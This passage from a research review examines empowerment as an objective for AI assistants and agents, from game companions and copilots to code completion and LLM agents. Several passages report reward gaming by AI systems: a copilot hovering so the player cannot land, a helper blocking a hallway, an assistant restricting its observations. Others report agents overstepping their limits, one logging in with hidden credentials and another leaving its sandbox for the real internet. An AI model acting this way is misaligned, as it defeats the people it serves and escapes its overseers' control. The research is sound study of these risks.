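$\mathfrak{E}_P$ is the player's empowerment and $\mathfrak{E}_C$ is the companion's. $\mathfrak{E}_{C\to P}$ is *transfer empowerment*, the capacity of the channel from the companion's actions to the player's sensors. It is high when the companion is well placed to affect the player's situation. Each quantity is an average over the player's possible next moves. The researchers found the three weights by trial and error.

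They tried the rule in a simple dungeon game, where characters take turns to step, shoot or wait. When an enemy was about to shoot the player, the companion killed the enemy, because a dead player has zero empowerment. If the companion had maximised only its own empowerment, it would have stayed out of a narrow corridor where it could only go forwards or back. With a weight of at least 0.3 on transfer empowerment, it followed the player through. It also stayed off the squares directly in front of and beside the player, where it would have been in the way.

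The basic formula needed two changes. In most games a wounded character fights as well as a healthy one until its health runs out, so a companion that looks only two turns ahead doesn't respond to a wound that will matter in five. Guckelsberger and colleagues therefore made the companion calculate as if wounds caused actions to fail, so that at 30% health each action would work 30% of the time. The companion also tended to flee from the player, because it gave equal weight to everything the player could do, including shooting it. The researchers fixed this by making the companion ignore any player action likely to reduce its own empowerment to zero. They call this trust and consider it necessary for supportive behaviour. The companion therefore needed an assumption about what the player would do, though not about the player's goal.

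In the last scenario, enemies threatened both characters at once. If the player could survive a hit, the companion first saved itself, let the player take the damage, and then killed the player's attacker. If the player had one health point left, the companion sacrificed itself. These choices are sensible, but the evidence is limited to a few scenarios that the researchers designed and watched. No human players took part, so the study did not show whether people would find such a companion helpful. *New And Surprising Ways To Be Mean* (2018) reversed the rule to create opponents that raise their own empowerment and lower the player's.

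Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, applied a similar combination to robots. The laws in the title come from Isaac Asimov's stories. A robot may not harm a human or allow one to come to harm, must obey humans, and must protect itself, with the earlier laws taking priority. A robot can't follow such rules without understanding words like "harm", whose meaning even lawyers dispute. Salge and Polani proposed to replace each law with a quantity that a robot could calculate:

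- *Human empowerment*, the capacity from the person's actions to the person's sensors, stands in for the law against harm. Injury, confinement and obstruction all lower it.
- *Human-to-robot transfer empowerment*, the capacity from the person's actions to the robot's sensors, stands in for obedience. It is high if the robot stays where the person can affect it and responds to them reliably.
- *Robot empowerment*, the capacity from the robot's actions to its own sensors, stands in for self-protection, since a broken robot has none.

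In one of their simulations, a laser beam that is harmless to the robot blocks a person's way. The person's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam, because the person can then walk past. Blocking the beam only matters when the person is close to it, so the robot has no reason to do so while the person is elsewhere. In another simulation, the robot copies the person's movements whenever it can see the person. Because the robot does this reliably, it extends the person's influence, and a person who notices the pattern could use it to give the robot commands.

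Salge and Polani measure transfer empowerment from the person to the robot, whereas in the dungeon game it ran from the companion to the player. They prefer their direction because control over a shared object is limited. If one party fully determines where the object goes, the other has no control over it, so a robot rewarded for influencing a person would have an incentive to take control away from that person.

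Nobody had worked out how to weigh the three quantities. Asimov's strict ranking doesn't work, because almost every action slightly changes human empowerment, so the other two would almost never count. In Salge and Polani's example, a robot following the ranking would not scratch one person to save every robot on Earth. They conjectured that human empowerment over a long enough horizon would settle such cases, since people without robots would later be able to do less, but nobody could compute empowerment over such horizons. Short horizons also cause a problem for the law against harm. A robot that looks a few seconds ahead can stop someone from falling into a pit, but it would see an environmental law only as a loss of empowerment, because such laws, like many other rules, restrict people now to preserve their options later.

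### Assistance via empowerment

*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) was the first paper to test the idea with human users. In its example, a robot operates four doors. A person is heading for door C, but the robot infers that they want B and opens only B. A robot that raises empowerment would open both B and C. Opening A or D would not raise the person's empowerment, because A is too small for them and D leads to the same place as C.

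They used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as possible. The assistant's reward is

$$R = R_{\text{original}} + c\,\mathfrak{E}_{\text{human}}.$$

$R_{\text{original}}$ covers whatever else the assistant should do, such as avoiding collisions, and $c$ sets the weight of the person's empowerment.

Calculating $\mathfrak{E}_{\text{human}}$ was too slow for an assistant that learns alongside a person, so Du and colleagues also devised a proxy. From the current state, the program simulates several random sequences of actions and records where each one ends. The variance of these final states replaces empowerment in the reward. Like empowerment, the proxy was highest when a simulated pendulum was upright.

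Variance can rank positions differently from empowerment, though, because it measures how far apart the outcomes are instead of how many can be told apart. Suppose one position on a line lets a person reach only the points −10 and 10, and another lets them reach −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. The first has a variance of 100 and an empowerment of 1 bit, while the second has a variance of 2 and an empowerment of 2.32 bits. Noise can also inflate the proxy, because random gusts spread out the final states without giving anyone control. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the proxy assumes weak noise that is the same everywhere.

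Their first experiment used a simulated person on a grid who was boxed in by blocks too heavy for them to move. The assistant could move the blocks but could not see the person's goal. The researchers compared this assistant with one that inferred the goal from the person's steps. They ran 100 trials, placing the goal at random in each, and counted a trial as a failure if the person had not reached the goal after 1000 steps. The table gives success rates, with the average number of steps in successful trials in brackets.

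| Assistant | Person boxed in at the centre | Person boxed in at a corner |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the goal | 100% (1.91) | 100% (4.10) |
| Infers it from two candidates, one correct | 100% (2.57) | 100% (4.35) |
| Infers it from two candidates, neither correct | 55% (3.30) | 92% (4.51) |
| Infers it from every space on the grid | 50% (2.27) | 90% (4.35) |
| Raises empowerment | 100% (4.80) | 100% (5.24) |
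| Raises the variance proxy | 100% (6.71) | 99% (8.79) |

Goal inference is therefore the better method if the list of goals is short and correct. At the centre, the person needed nearly twice as many steps with the empowerment assistant, but that assistant never failed, while goal inference failed half the time with a long list. In every failure, the assistant guessed wrong and put a block on the real goal, and the person waited beside it. The assistant learned nothing new from the waiting, so neither of them did anything further. A better inference program might have treated the waiting as evidence, so the 50% failure rate is partly due to the particular program used in the comparison. Du and colleagues suggested a hybrid that switches to raising empowerment when the person is stuck, which would have moved the block.

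### The Lunar Lander study

The second experiment used *Lunar Lander*, a game in which a player fires three thrusters to bring a spacecraft down between two flags. Most people find it very difficult. A program called a copilot received the player's commands and could override them. It learned with or without an added reward for the variance of the lander's final positions, estimated from ten random simulations at each state.

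Twenty people each played 25 practice rounds, then 50 rounds with each copilot, without being told how the two differed. The researchers varied the order so that practice would not favor whichever copilot came second. Both copilots had already trained for 500 rounds with a simulated pilot and continued to learn during play. Players landed successfully in 17% of rounds with the ordinary copilot and 33% with the one that had the empowerment bonus. The standard deviations were 9 and 7 percentage points, and a difference this large would be very unlikely to arise by chance ($p < 0.0001$).

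The bonus clearly helped people land, but it is less clear that it did so by giving them more influence. When asked whether they had enough control over the lander, players gave the empowerment copilot 4.7 out of 7 and the other copilot 3.6, but this difference was not statistically significant after a correction for the number of questions. They agreed significantly more strongly that the empowerment copilot made parts of the task easier. Their comments suggest that it kept the craft slow and steady but left them with less sideways control.

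Tests with simulated pilots raise the same doubt. A pilot that pressed buttons wrongly 30% of the time landed in 8.5% of rounds with the ordinary copilot and 30.7% with the empowerment copilot. But the landing rate also rose, from 5.9% to 9.7%, for a pilot that never pressed anything. That pilot had no influence to raise, so the copilot must have become better at landing alone. The bonus doesn't distinguish between increasing the pilot's influence and improving the copilot's own landing, because it measures where the lander could go, and both of them steer it.

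The study also doesn't show that an assistant can work without goals, because both copilots received a reward during training for landing at the right site. They couldn't see the site, but they could learn to guess it from the player's last 20 commands. Du and colleagues also had to keep the weight on the bonus small, because with a large one the copilot hovered and kept the player from landing.

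### Counting another agent's choices

Franzmeyer and colleagues removed the goal from the reward entirely in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (2021). Their helper learns only from how much choice another agent has, and they proposed three ways to measure this. *Discrete choice* counts the states the other agent can reach within a given number of steps. *Entropic choice* is the entropy of that agent's later state. *Immediate choice* is the entropy of that agent's next action. This measure takes the least computation to estimate because it doesn't require predicting future states.

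Discrete choice, entropic choice and immediate choice are all related to empowerment. Without noise, empowerment is the logarithm of discrete choice. Entropic choice is the first term of the formula $H(S') - H(S'\mid A)$ and leaves out the term that subtracts noise. A lamp that flickers at random would add a full bit to a person's entropic choice, though they have no control over it. Immediate choice leaves out consequences, so it stays high for someone who presses many different buttons that do nothing.

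The helpers learned to open a door for another agent in a small grid and to assist in a foraging task and a game of tag. They did about as well as agents trained explicitly to cooperate, and sometimes better. But in a grid with a dead end, a helper with a short horizon blocked the hallway. Few states are within a few steps of a dead end, so a helper that counts only those states can score well by keeping the other agent out, even if that agent's goal is inside. A longer horizon helps in such a grid, but it makes the states harder to count. Franzmeyer and colleagues tested the helpers with other programs, so their results don't show how people would respond.

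### Learning influence from experience

Counting states and simulating random futures both become impractical when a state is a camera image or a busy kitchen. In 2024, Myers and colleagues addressed this in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*. They gave up on capacity and trained an assistant to raise effective empowerment, the influence that a person has under their actual behaviour. Their objective is

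$$\mathcal{E} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, I(A^H_t;\,S^+\mid s_t)\right].$$

$A^H_t$ is the human's action at step $t$, and $S^+$ is the state at a random horizon, as in Ji and colleagues' work. The chance of stopping at each step is $1-\gamma$, so a $\gamma$ close to 1 gives a long horizon. $\gamma$ also discounts the sum, so influence next minute counts for more than influence next year. Because the objective is a sum over time, the assistant can benefit from moving an obstacle well before the person reaches it. An assistant trained to consider only the current step performed far worse.

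The method estimates the mutual information with three neural networks, each of which turns its input into a vector (a list of numbers). The first, $\phi(s,a_R,a_H)$, receives the current state and the actions of the robot and the human. The second, $\phi'(s,a_R)$, receives only the current state and the robot's action. The third, $\psi(s^+)$, receives a later state. Contrastive training takes a batch of recorded moments, shuffles the states that followed them, and adjusts the networks until they match each moment with a state that followed it. The program scores each possible match by multiplying the two vectors together (an inner product).

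Once the networks are good at this, each score is the logarithm of how much more likely the later state is, given the moment, than it is in general. Subtracting one score from the other leaves the part due to the human's action, and that is the assistant's reward:

$$r = \bigl(\phi(s,a_R,a_H)-\phi'(s,a_R)\bigr)^{\top}\psi(s^+) \;\approx\; \log\frac{p(s^+\mid s,a_R,a_H)}{p(s^+\mid s,a_R)} + \text{constant}.$$

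The constant doesn't depend on what the assistant does, so it doesn't affect what the assistant learns. Suppose the person in the corridor with four doors uses each door equally often. Knowing which door they chose raises the probability of the room they end up in from 1/4 to 1, so with base-2 logarithms the reward is 2 bits. If the robot has blocked three of the doors and the person always ends up in the same room, knowing their choice doesn't change the probability, and the reward is zero.

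The method requires no model of the world and no list of action sequences, but it gives no credit for options that the person never uses. An assistant that clears a fire exit gets no reward for it if nobody used the exit during training. Myers and colleagues consider this an advantage because the assistant concentrates on states that the person shows some interest in reaching, but it would be a defect in an assistant meant to preserve people's rights and emergency options.

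### Does more influence mean more reward?

Myers and colleagues also proved what they believe to be the first formal link between empowerment and reward. Let $J$ be the discounted reward that a person collects, averaged over the goals they might have, on a scale from 0 to 1. Let $\beta$ measure how strongly the person favours better actions over worse ones. The theorem states that, for a sufficiently large $\gamma$,

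$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}} \;\le\; \frac{\beta}{e}\,J,$$

where $e$ is about 2.72 and $\mathcal{E}$ is in nats. Rearranged, $J$ is at least $(e/\beta)\sqrt{\mathcal{E}}$. If $\beta$ is 1 and effective empowerment is 0.01 nats, for example, the average reward is at least 0.27. This is a minimum and nothing more. A person whose robot does everything for them could have a high reward and no effective empowerment, and an increase in empowerment raises the guaranteed reward without necessarily raising the actual one.

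The theorem also assumes that every state is equally likely to be the person's goal. In a kitchen, a plate on the floor behind the fridge would be as likely a goal as a plate on the table. Real goals are concentrated in a tiny share of the possible states, so an assistant could improve the average over all states while making those few harder to reach. Myers and colleagues say that the argument can work for other distributions if a correction term favours more likely goals. But calculating that term requires knowing which goals are likely, which the method was supposed to make unnecessary. Even then, the result would be an average, with no guarantee for a particular person's goal.

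Another assumption is that the person and the robot can reach every state, given unlimited time. This holds automatically in a game that restarts after each round. Outside games, people die, species become extinct and money runs out. The theorem doesn't cover these irreversible losses, which an assistant most needs to avoid.

The requirement of a long horizon causes a further difficulty. Suppose a person sets a lamp at every step with a perfectly reliable switch, choosing on and off equally often. Each choice determines only the next state, because the person then chooses again. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the next state has a one-in-ten chance of being the one drawn, and the whole discounted sum is about 0.05 nats. The sum falls to about 0.005 nats with $\gamma = 0.99$ and about 0.0005 with $\gamma = 0.999$. If $\beta$ is 1, the guaranteed reward falls from 0.19 to 0.06 between those last two values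 of $\gamma$, and it approaches zero as $\gamma$ approaches 1, although the person controls the lamp perfectly throughout.

The proof relies on this fading. In the limit, if the person's goal is fixed, the later state does not depend on what they did at any one step. An action can still carry information about the distant future, but only because it is evidence of the goal, which also guides the person's later actions. For example, someone who packs a suitcase today will probably be abroad next week, and both result from their plan to travel. The action and the later state then have a common cause, as the barometer and the rain do, so their mutual information does not measure influence.

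The theorem does not specify how large $\gamma$ must be, and the researchers' standard setting was 0.9. The theorem therefore gives little reason to expect their assistant to help anyone, and the case for the method depends on its performance in experiments.

### Blocks and kitchens

One set of experiments reused the grid with movable blocks, adding versions with 5, 7 and 10 blocks to the original version with 2. With 2 blocks, the new method eventually did as well as the variance proxy, but learned more slowly. With more blocks, it did much better than the proxy, which did worse than an assistant that moved at random. Programs that inferred the person's goal or reward also failed on all but the easiest version. Du and colleagues' proxy had thus succeeded partly because their grid was so simple.

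The other experiments used *Overcooked*, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen and score points by serving dishes. A program trained to imitate human players played the human's role. The table shows the average scores in three kitchens.

| Kitchen | Myers and colleagues | Reward inference | Variance proxy | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.00 | 60.33 | 36.71 | 59.36 |
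| Coordination Ring | 8.40 | 5.96 | 5.69 | 6.02 |
| Cramped Room | 91.33 | 39.24 | 5.13 | 69.26 |

The new method had the highest score in every kitchen. Random actions are the most useful baseline because the two rival methods were often no better. In the Cramped Room, the proxy scored 5 points while an assistant acting at random scored 69, so the proxy was getting in the way. The new method scored 21% more than random actions in the first kitchen, 40% more in the second and 32% more in the third. These gains are real, though far smaller than the comparison with the proxy suggests, and the assistant made them without being told to care about the game's rules.

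In the Coordination Ring, the trained assistant waited until the human had put an onion in an empty pot, then added another to the same pot. Using a second pot that was nearly full might have finished a dish sooner, but the assistant's reward encouraged it to build on what the human had just done.

Since no real people played, the experiments don't show whether a person would adapt to such an assistant or find it annoying. The method also requires a record of the human's actions, which a household robot would have to infer from what it sees. It assumes that the human and the assistant observe the same state. Myers and colleagues warn that an assistant able to restrict its own observations might increase its reward by doing so, without helping the human.

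They say that perhaps the main risk is that raising people's empowerment can conflict with their goals. A couple who have a child can go to fewer places on holiday, so an assistant that maximized their options might try to stop them from having one. Their experiments had a single human, but a developer could choose to empower any one person in a group, or reverse the sign of the reward to weaken a political opponent. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* later added a bystander to the user and the assistant, and found that the assistant can harm others even without such intent.

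## Language models and the empowerment of their users

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word, based on the text so far. Coding assistants built on these models suggest how a program might continue, and the programmer either presses a key to accept the suggestion or keeps typing. Empowerment can be applied here by treating the document so far as the state and what the person types or accepts as the action.

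Channel capacity is of little use here, though, because it is the same at every point in every document. An editor records every keystroke correctly, so a writer who adds ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can always produce any of $10^{50}$ documents, which is a capacity of 166 bits. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues instead used effective empowerment, which varies with the text because people's next words are much easier to predict in some places than in others.

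The idea comes from boilerplate, the standard lines of code that nearly every programmer would write the same way. Someone typing boilerplate has little effective empowerment at that moment, because what they type is easy to predict. The assistant should therefore write the boilerplate and stop where the programmer has a real choice to make.

### The Empower algorithm

The method, called Empower, turns finished programs into training examples:

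1. Cut a program at a random point. The text before the cut, $\ell_{1:n}$, is the state, and the text after it is what the writer did next.
2. Use a language model $\hat\pi$ to calculate the probability of each token after the cut, and multiply these probabilities together as the passage gets longer.
3. Keep the longest passage whose combined probability is above $2^{-\eta}$, where the researchers choose $\eta$:

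$$i^* = \arg\max_i\,\{\,i : -\log_2 \hat\pi(\ell_{n+1:n+i}\mid \ell_{1:n}) < \eta\,\}.$$

4. Train the assistant to write these $i^*$ tokens after that beginning, and then stop.

Suppose the cut comes after `for i in`, and the writer went on with `range(n):`. If the model gives the five tokens `range`, `(`, `n`, `)` and `:` probabilities of 97%, 99%, 90%, 95% and 99%, their joint probability is 81%. The next token begins the body of the loop, where programs differ, and the model gives it 30%. Including it lowers the joint probability to 24%. With $\eta = 0.32$ the cutoff is 80%, so the assistant learns to write `range(n):` and leave the rest to the programmer.

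Empower doesn't need ratings, tests or records of which suggestions people accepted. According to the 2026 abstract from the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), it needs only examples of human-written text, but in the experiments a language model wrote the examples. The researchers had the model, Gemma-3-27B-it, attempt 4,138 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, and kept both the right and wrong answers. The model that calculated the probabilities saw only the code, without the problem it was meant to solve.

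### Predictable text can still matter

Ellis and colleagues connect the algorithm to empowerment through an upper bound. They consider a single step, in which the person types one token $\ell^H_{n+1}$ and $\ell^+$ is the state that follows:

$$I(\ell^H_{n+1};\,\ell^+\mid \ell_{1:n}) = H(\ell^H_{n+1}\mid \ell_{1:n}) - H(\ell^H_{n+1}\mid \ell^+,\ell_{1:n}) \;\le\; H(\ell^H_{n+1}\mid \ell_{1:n}).$$

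The inequality holds because the entropy they subtract can't be negative. They then estimate the remaining entropy from one sample, as $-\log_2\hat\pi$ of the token that the writer typed, which can be far from the true value. For the bent coin with an entropy of 0.47 bits, the estimate is 0.15 bits if the coin lands heads and 3.32 bits if it lands tails. The true entropy also depends on how this person writes, while $\hat\pi$ reflects how programmers in general write, so a programmer with unusual habits will get completions typical of other programmers.

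The bound supports only half of the argument. If text is predictable, the person had little effective empowerment in typing it, so they lose little when an assistant types it for them. But the unpredictable text left to the person isn't necessarily influential, because the bound only limits how high empowerment can be.

If $\ell^+$ is the document with the new token in it, the document determines which token the person typed, so the subtracted entropy is zero and effective empowerment equals the unpredictability of the typing. The weakness is therefore more in the choice of the document as the outcome than in the inequality, because people usually write code for what it does. Suppose a programmer is equally likely to name a variable `i`, `j`, `k` or `n`. That choice has 2 bits of entropy and no effect on what the program does. A few tokens later they have to choose between `<` and `<=`, and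 nine times out of ten programmers write `<` here. This choice has only 0.47 bits of entropy, but it may determine whether the program works. With a cutoff of 80%, Empower can train an assistant to fill in the `<` and leave the programmer to name the variable.

The formula is also limited because it looks only one token ahead. Writing boilerplate for someone helps because it gets them to the decisions that matter sooner, but the formula doesn't include those decisions.

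Research on authorship shows that surprise and significance can differ greatly. *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) proposed measuring a person's share of an AI-assisted text by how much their prompt reduces the text's surprise, as calculated by a language model. If a text carries 100 nats of surprise without the prompt and 40 with it, the person's share is 60%. The score fell as expected when people supplied less, from a full draft to a summary, a title or only a subject, and it agreed with human judges on 96% of pairs.

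In *Likelihood Is Not Authorship*, Amin, Lu and Yin (2026) added eight random codes to a prompt that gave only a title, and told the model to include them in the article. The average human share rose from 55% to 75%, which was higher than for articles written from a summary of the key ideas. With another model, the same articles averaged 85% when scored with the whole prompt and 15% when scored with the codes removed from the prompt. A random code is almost impossible to guess without the prompt but trivial to copy from it, so it raises the human share a lot while adding nothing to the article.

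Amin and colleagues did not test Empower, and an assistant is sensible to stop before a random code, since it would guess wrong. But their result counts against measuring a person's influence by whatever they still have to type.

Predictability also depends on the model making the predictions. A better model, or one given the problem, would predict longer passages confidently, so with the same $\eta$ the assistant would leave less to the programmer. If a model could predict an entire program from its first line, Empower would train the assistant to write all of it. The formula would show no loss to the programmer, because it gives a person whose every token is predictable an effective empowerment of zero.

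### Tests with a simulated programmer

Ellis and colleagues first tested Empower with language models in the role of the human, using 554 contest problems from LiveCodeBench. The assistant and the simulated programmer worked on each problem for up to 50 rounds. In each round, the assistant suggested code, and the programmer accepted or rejected it and then added up to ten tokens. The table shows the share of problems solved with Gemma as the programmer and three different models as the assistant. All standard errors are between 1 and 2 percentage points.

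| Assistant's training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empower | 17.6% | 17.8% | 17.0% |
| Next 20 tokens of each program | 7.0% | 8.6% | 8.8% |
| Next 10 tokens of each program | 6.2% | 10.1% | 10.1% |
| None, suggestions capped at 10 tokens | 6.4% | 9.0% | 6.2% |
| None, no cap | 6.4% | 9.2% | 8.6% |

Empower came first by a wide margin with all three models. It also came first when a larger Llama model acted as the programmer. That test included an assistant trained on passages of random length, which solved 11% of the problems with Llama-3.1-8B, against 28% for Empower, so it matters where suggestions stop, and varying their length isn't enough.

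The simulated programmer never worked alone in the published runs, so the results rank the assistants but don't show whether any of them was better than no assistant. Some of the competing assistants may have been harmful. With Llama as the programmer, five of the six assistants trained on a fixed number of tokens did worse than the same models with no extra training.

The study's best-known figure comes from its original 2025 abstract, which reported that Empower raised the simulated programmer's success rate by an average of 192% over a trained baseline. In the detailed results, the average gain over the 20-token baseline is about 117% with Gemma as the programmer and 98% with Llama. Only one combination of models comes close to 192%. The ICML abstract omits the 192% figure.

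The researchers also scored solutions by the effort they took. A correct program scored $0.999^{\,0.1r + 0.5w}$, where $r$ is the number of tokens the programmer had to read and $w$ the number they had to write, and an incorrect program scored 0. For example, a correct program that took 500 tokens of reading and 200 of writing scores 0.86. Empower had the highest average on this measure too. The weights assume that writing a token is five times as hard as checking one, which favours assistants that people can trust without much checking.

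How often the programmer accepted suggestions was a poor guide to their usefulness. When Llama was the programmer, it accepted suggestions from the untrained assistants with a 10-token cap more often than Empower's, but it solved fewer problems with those assistants.

### The study with 18 programmers

Eighteen people then tried two assistants in a code editor. Both assistants used Llama-3.1-8B, one with Empower's training and the other with no extra training and a limit of 20 tokens per suggestion. Each person worked on one of two Python problems, either moving a player around a grid with lava or simulating a keyboard with some odd keys. They spent 25 minutes on the problem with no assistant, then 15 minutes on the same problem with each assistant. The order of the assistants was random, and neither the participants nor the researchers knew which was which.

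| | Empower | Untrained, 20-token cap | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants who would enjoy using it more | 78% | 22% | 0.015 |
| Participants who found it more relevant | 61% | 39% | 0.240 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% | 0.0002 |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 | 0.0118 |
| Suggestions per participant | about 208 | about 333 | |
| Average length in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 | |

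Fourteen of the 18 participants chose Empower, which is real evidence of a preference, but the sample is small. The 95% confidence interval for the share who prefer Empower runs from about 52% to 94%. The p-value of 0.015 is the chance that 14 or more would choose Empower if people had no preference. It doubles to 0.031 if equally lopsided results for the other assistant are also counted. The difference in relevance could easily be due to chance.

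The acceptance rates are weaker evidence than they seem. The p-value of 0.0002 is about what results from treating the roughly 9,700 suggestions as independent, even though only 18 people received them. Participants also accepted more suggestions in total from the other assistant, which they liked less. On average, each person accepted about 21 of its 333 suggestions and about 17 of Empower's 208.

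The figures for deleted text also depend on length, because Empower's suggestions were about half as long and left less to delete. If accepted suggestions were of average length, participants deleted about 22% of the text they accepted from Empower and 16% of the text they accepted from the other assistant. Still, 17 of the 18 participants said they had to delete Empower's work less often, so the two assistants clearly felt different to use.

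It is hard to say why people preferred Empower, because it differed from the other assistant in three ways. It had been trained on contest code, it made shorter suggestions, and it could stop at a sensible point instead of at the length cap. The assistants trained on a fixed number of tokens would have been a fairer comparison, but they were used only in the simulations.

Even a fairer comparison might not show that empowerment was the reason. An assistant that makes suggestions only when it is confident will be wrong less often, and people may just like that. Empower's training rule is a confidence threshold, so the result would be the same whether people liked keeping the important choices or were only annoyed less. The researchers asked participants about relevance, deletions and enjoyment but not about control, and did not estimate their empowerment.

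The threshold $\eta$ also changed between the experiments. In the simulations it was 0.32, which limits training passages to those with a probability above 80%. In the study with people it was 4, which lowers the cutoff to one in sixteen, because participants in a pilot preferred that setting. A 20-token passage qualifies at that level if the model gives each token a probability of 87%, which is a loose standard for what counts as obvious. Gemma, which simulated the programmers, accepted 67% of the suggestions from Empower's Llama assistant, while people accepted 8%. Gemma was instructed to accept anything that helped and caused no bugs, whereas a person who is busy typing may not even read a suggestion.

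### Beyond code completion

Ellis and colleagues expect Empower to work for writing prose and navigating an application, but they tested it only on contest problems. *MindCopilot* (2026) similarly describes co-writing as a series of suggestions that a writer accepts, rejects or edits. It covers 60 articles in 16 areas of writing and a study with 30 people, but it doesn't train the assistant to increase empowerment.

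A more closely related method, described in *Maximizing Mutual Information Between Prompt and Response Improves LLM Performance*, trains a model to prefer the answer it gave to a person's actual prompt over one it gave to an unrelated prompt. This increases the mutual information between prompts and responses, which is close to effective empowerment with the response as the outcome. On tests of personalization, most of the small models in the study gained 3–16% over models that received only instructions. But a response that repeated the prompt word for word would also carry a lot of information about it, as the random codes did in the study of authorship.

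Education is a harder case for Empower. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), which tests whether chat assistants support their users' agency, includes simulated students who ask for guidance but not the answer. It counts learning as a form of support because learning increases what a person can do later, and cites empowerment as a related idea. A beginner may need to type boilerplate to learn it, but an assistant trained to write whatever most programmers would write takes over exactly the parts that a beginner has yet to master.

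User approval is also an unreliable sign of how much influence users keep. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) found in *Who's in Charge?* that users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential to disempower them. Reliance may also grow slowly. In Oberman's model of an AI adviser, following advice today makes a person more likely to follow it tomorrow, and a measure that covers only the next token can't capture this effect.

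### The agent's own empowerment

Language models increasingly act on their own by browsing websites or operating software. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner measured how much influence such an agent has. They wanted a test of ability that wouldn't require people to write a goal and a scoring rule for every task.

Their method, EELMA, estimates effective empowerment with the contrastive training that Myers and colleagues used in the kitchen. In text, many sentences can describe the same state. A program that counts strings would treat "The agent is located at x=2, y=1" and "the agent stands at x,y = 2,1" as two different states. EELMA first turns each observation and action into a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. In a small grid world described in varied language, its typical error was 0.05 bits,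 compared with 0.30 for counting. In the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between rods, the error was 0.13 bits for EELMA and 0.44 for counting.

In these games, agents with more empowerment also collected more reward, averaged over many random goals. Without the instruction to reason before acting, empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the grid world and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the puzzle, and reward fell too.

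The pattern was less consistent in realistic settings. On WebArena, which uses copies of real websites, the rank correlation between empowerment and reward was between 0.83 and 0.94 in three areas, but the shopping site showed no clear relationship. The difficulty there was reasoning about prices. When all the results were pooled, the correlation was only 0.39, but this was still higher than the correlations for measures of how varied an agent's behaviour was, none of which exceeded 0.16.

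A model can have high empowerment even when it fails at its tasks. One model did badly on a copy of Reddit yet had high empowerment because, in 40% of its attempts, it left the copy and browsed the real internet. In a customer-service test where every model failed nearly all the tasks, the smallest models had the highest empowerment. They invented invalid commands, and each one returned a different error message, so their actions carried a lot of information about what came next.

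EELMA may be more useful for noticing when an agent gains power. Song and colleagues hid a username and password on a shop's website and had agents look for them. GPT-4o found them and logged in on 137 of 182 attempts. Its estimated empowerment averaged 0.27 bits when it typed valid login details and −0.09 when it typed invalid ones. True mutual information can't be negative, so the estimates contain some error. But the difference is in the right direction, even though EELMA had no built-in information that passwords matter.

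All of these figures measure the AI agent's influence, not the user's. The actions in the formula are the agent's outputs, and any user is part of the agent's environment. Suppose a customer is equally likely to ask for a refund or an exchange, and the agent always does what they ask. Once the request is known, the agent's action is certain, so its effective empowerment is zero, while the customer has 1 bit. If the agent instead ignores the request and picks at random, it has 1 bit and the customer has none. An increase in the agent's empowerment may therefore mean that it serves people more capably or that it has started ignoring their requests. To tell which, a researcher would have to repeat the estimate with the user's messages as the actions.

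### Language models that write the world model

A researcher can also measure the user's influence by writing the situation down as a formal game, which lists the people and AI systems involved, what each can do and what may result. The researcher can then calculate any person's empowerment directly. Writing a game by hand for every situation would take far too long, so *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could produce the game from a written description.

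Five models each described nine simple games three times. Of the 135 results, 134 ran and were internally consistent, but only 28 had exactly the same structure as the researchers' version. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average structural match was 0.37. GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest, at 0.50. Claude Opus 5 scored lowest, at 0.17, although all its games ran. The models' main fault was including structure that the researchers' version didn't have.

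A game can score low without being wrong, because the score also drops when a model splits one state into several. But such splitting can change the calculated empowerment. In the corridor with four doors, a model that records only which room the person enters gives 2 bits, while one that also records whether they walk or run in gives 3 bits. Djaffal and colleagues also described 14 situations with and without the name of the country, and for most of the language models the name changed the structure of the game. That change alone could alter a person's calculated empowerment.

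## Why more channel capacity need not mean more power to reach goals

Channel capacity counts every difference a person can make, whether or not they want to make it. Recording whether a person walks or runs into a room can add one bit to their calculated empowerment, though few people would care which they did. A software company could also raise its users' empowerment by letting them recolour every button in an app, even if it removed the button that cancels a subscription.

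Klyubin and colleagues accepted this consequence for animals, as their example of the flash in the dark shows. It is harder to accept in a measure of human power. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object that capacity has no clear interpretation in terms of reaching goals, which they consider a key part of power. They propose a different measure, inspired by the capability approach of the economist Amartya Sen, who judged how well off people are by what they are able to do. Their measure requires a list of goals a person might have, but not knowledge of which ones the person actually has.

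### Goal-attainment capability

Heitzig and Potham define a goal as a set of states, namely all the states in which it is fulfilled. "The kitchen is clean" contains every state with a clean kitchen, whatever the weather or the time of day. For each goal $g$ on the list, they ask how likely the person would be to reach it, and how soon, if they pursued it. The answer is the person's goal-attainment capability:

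$$C_g(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } g \text{ is fulfilled in } s,\\ 0 & \text{if everything ends in } s \text{ without } g,\\ \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[C_g(s')\right] & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The discount $\gamma$ is slightly below 1, so a goal counts for less the longer it takes to reach. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a person certain to reach a goal in two steps has a capability of 0.81, and a person with a 50% chance of reaching it in two steps has about 0.41. The average over next states, $\mathbb{E}$, depends on a model of how the person would behave if they had that goal, and on how everyone else behaves.

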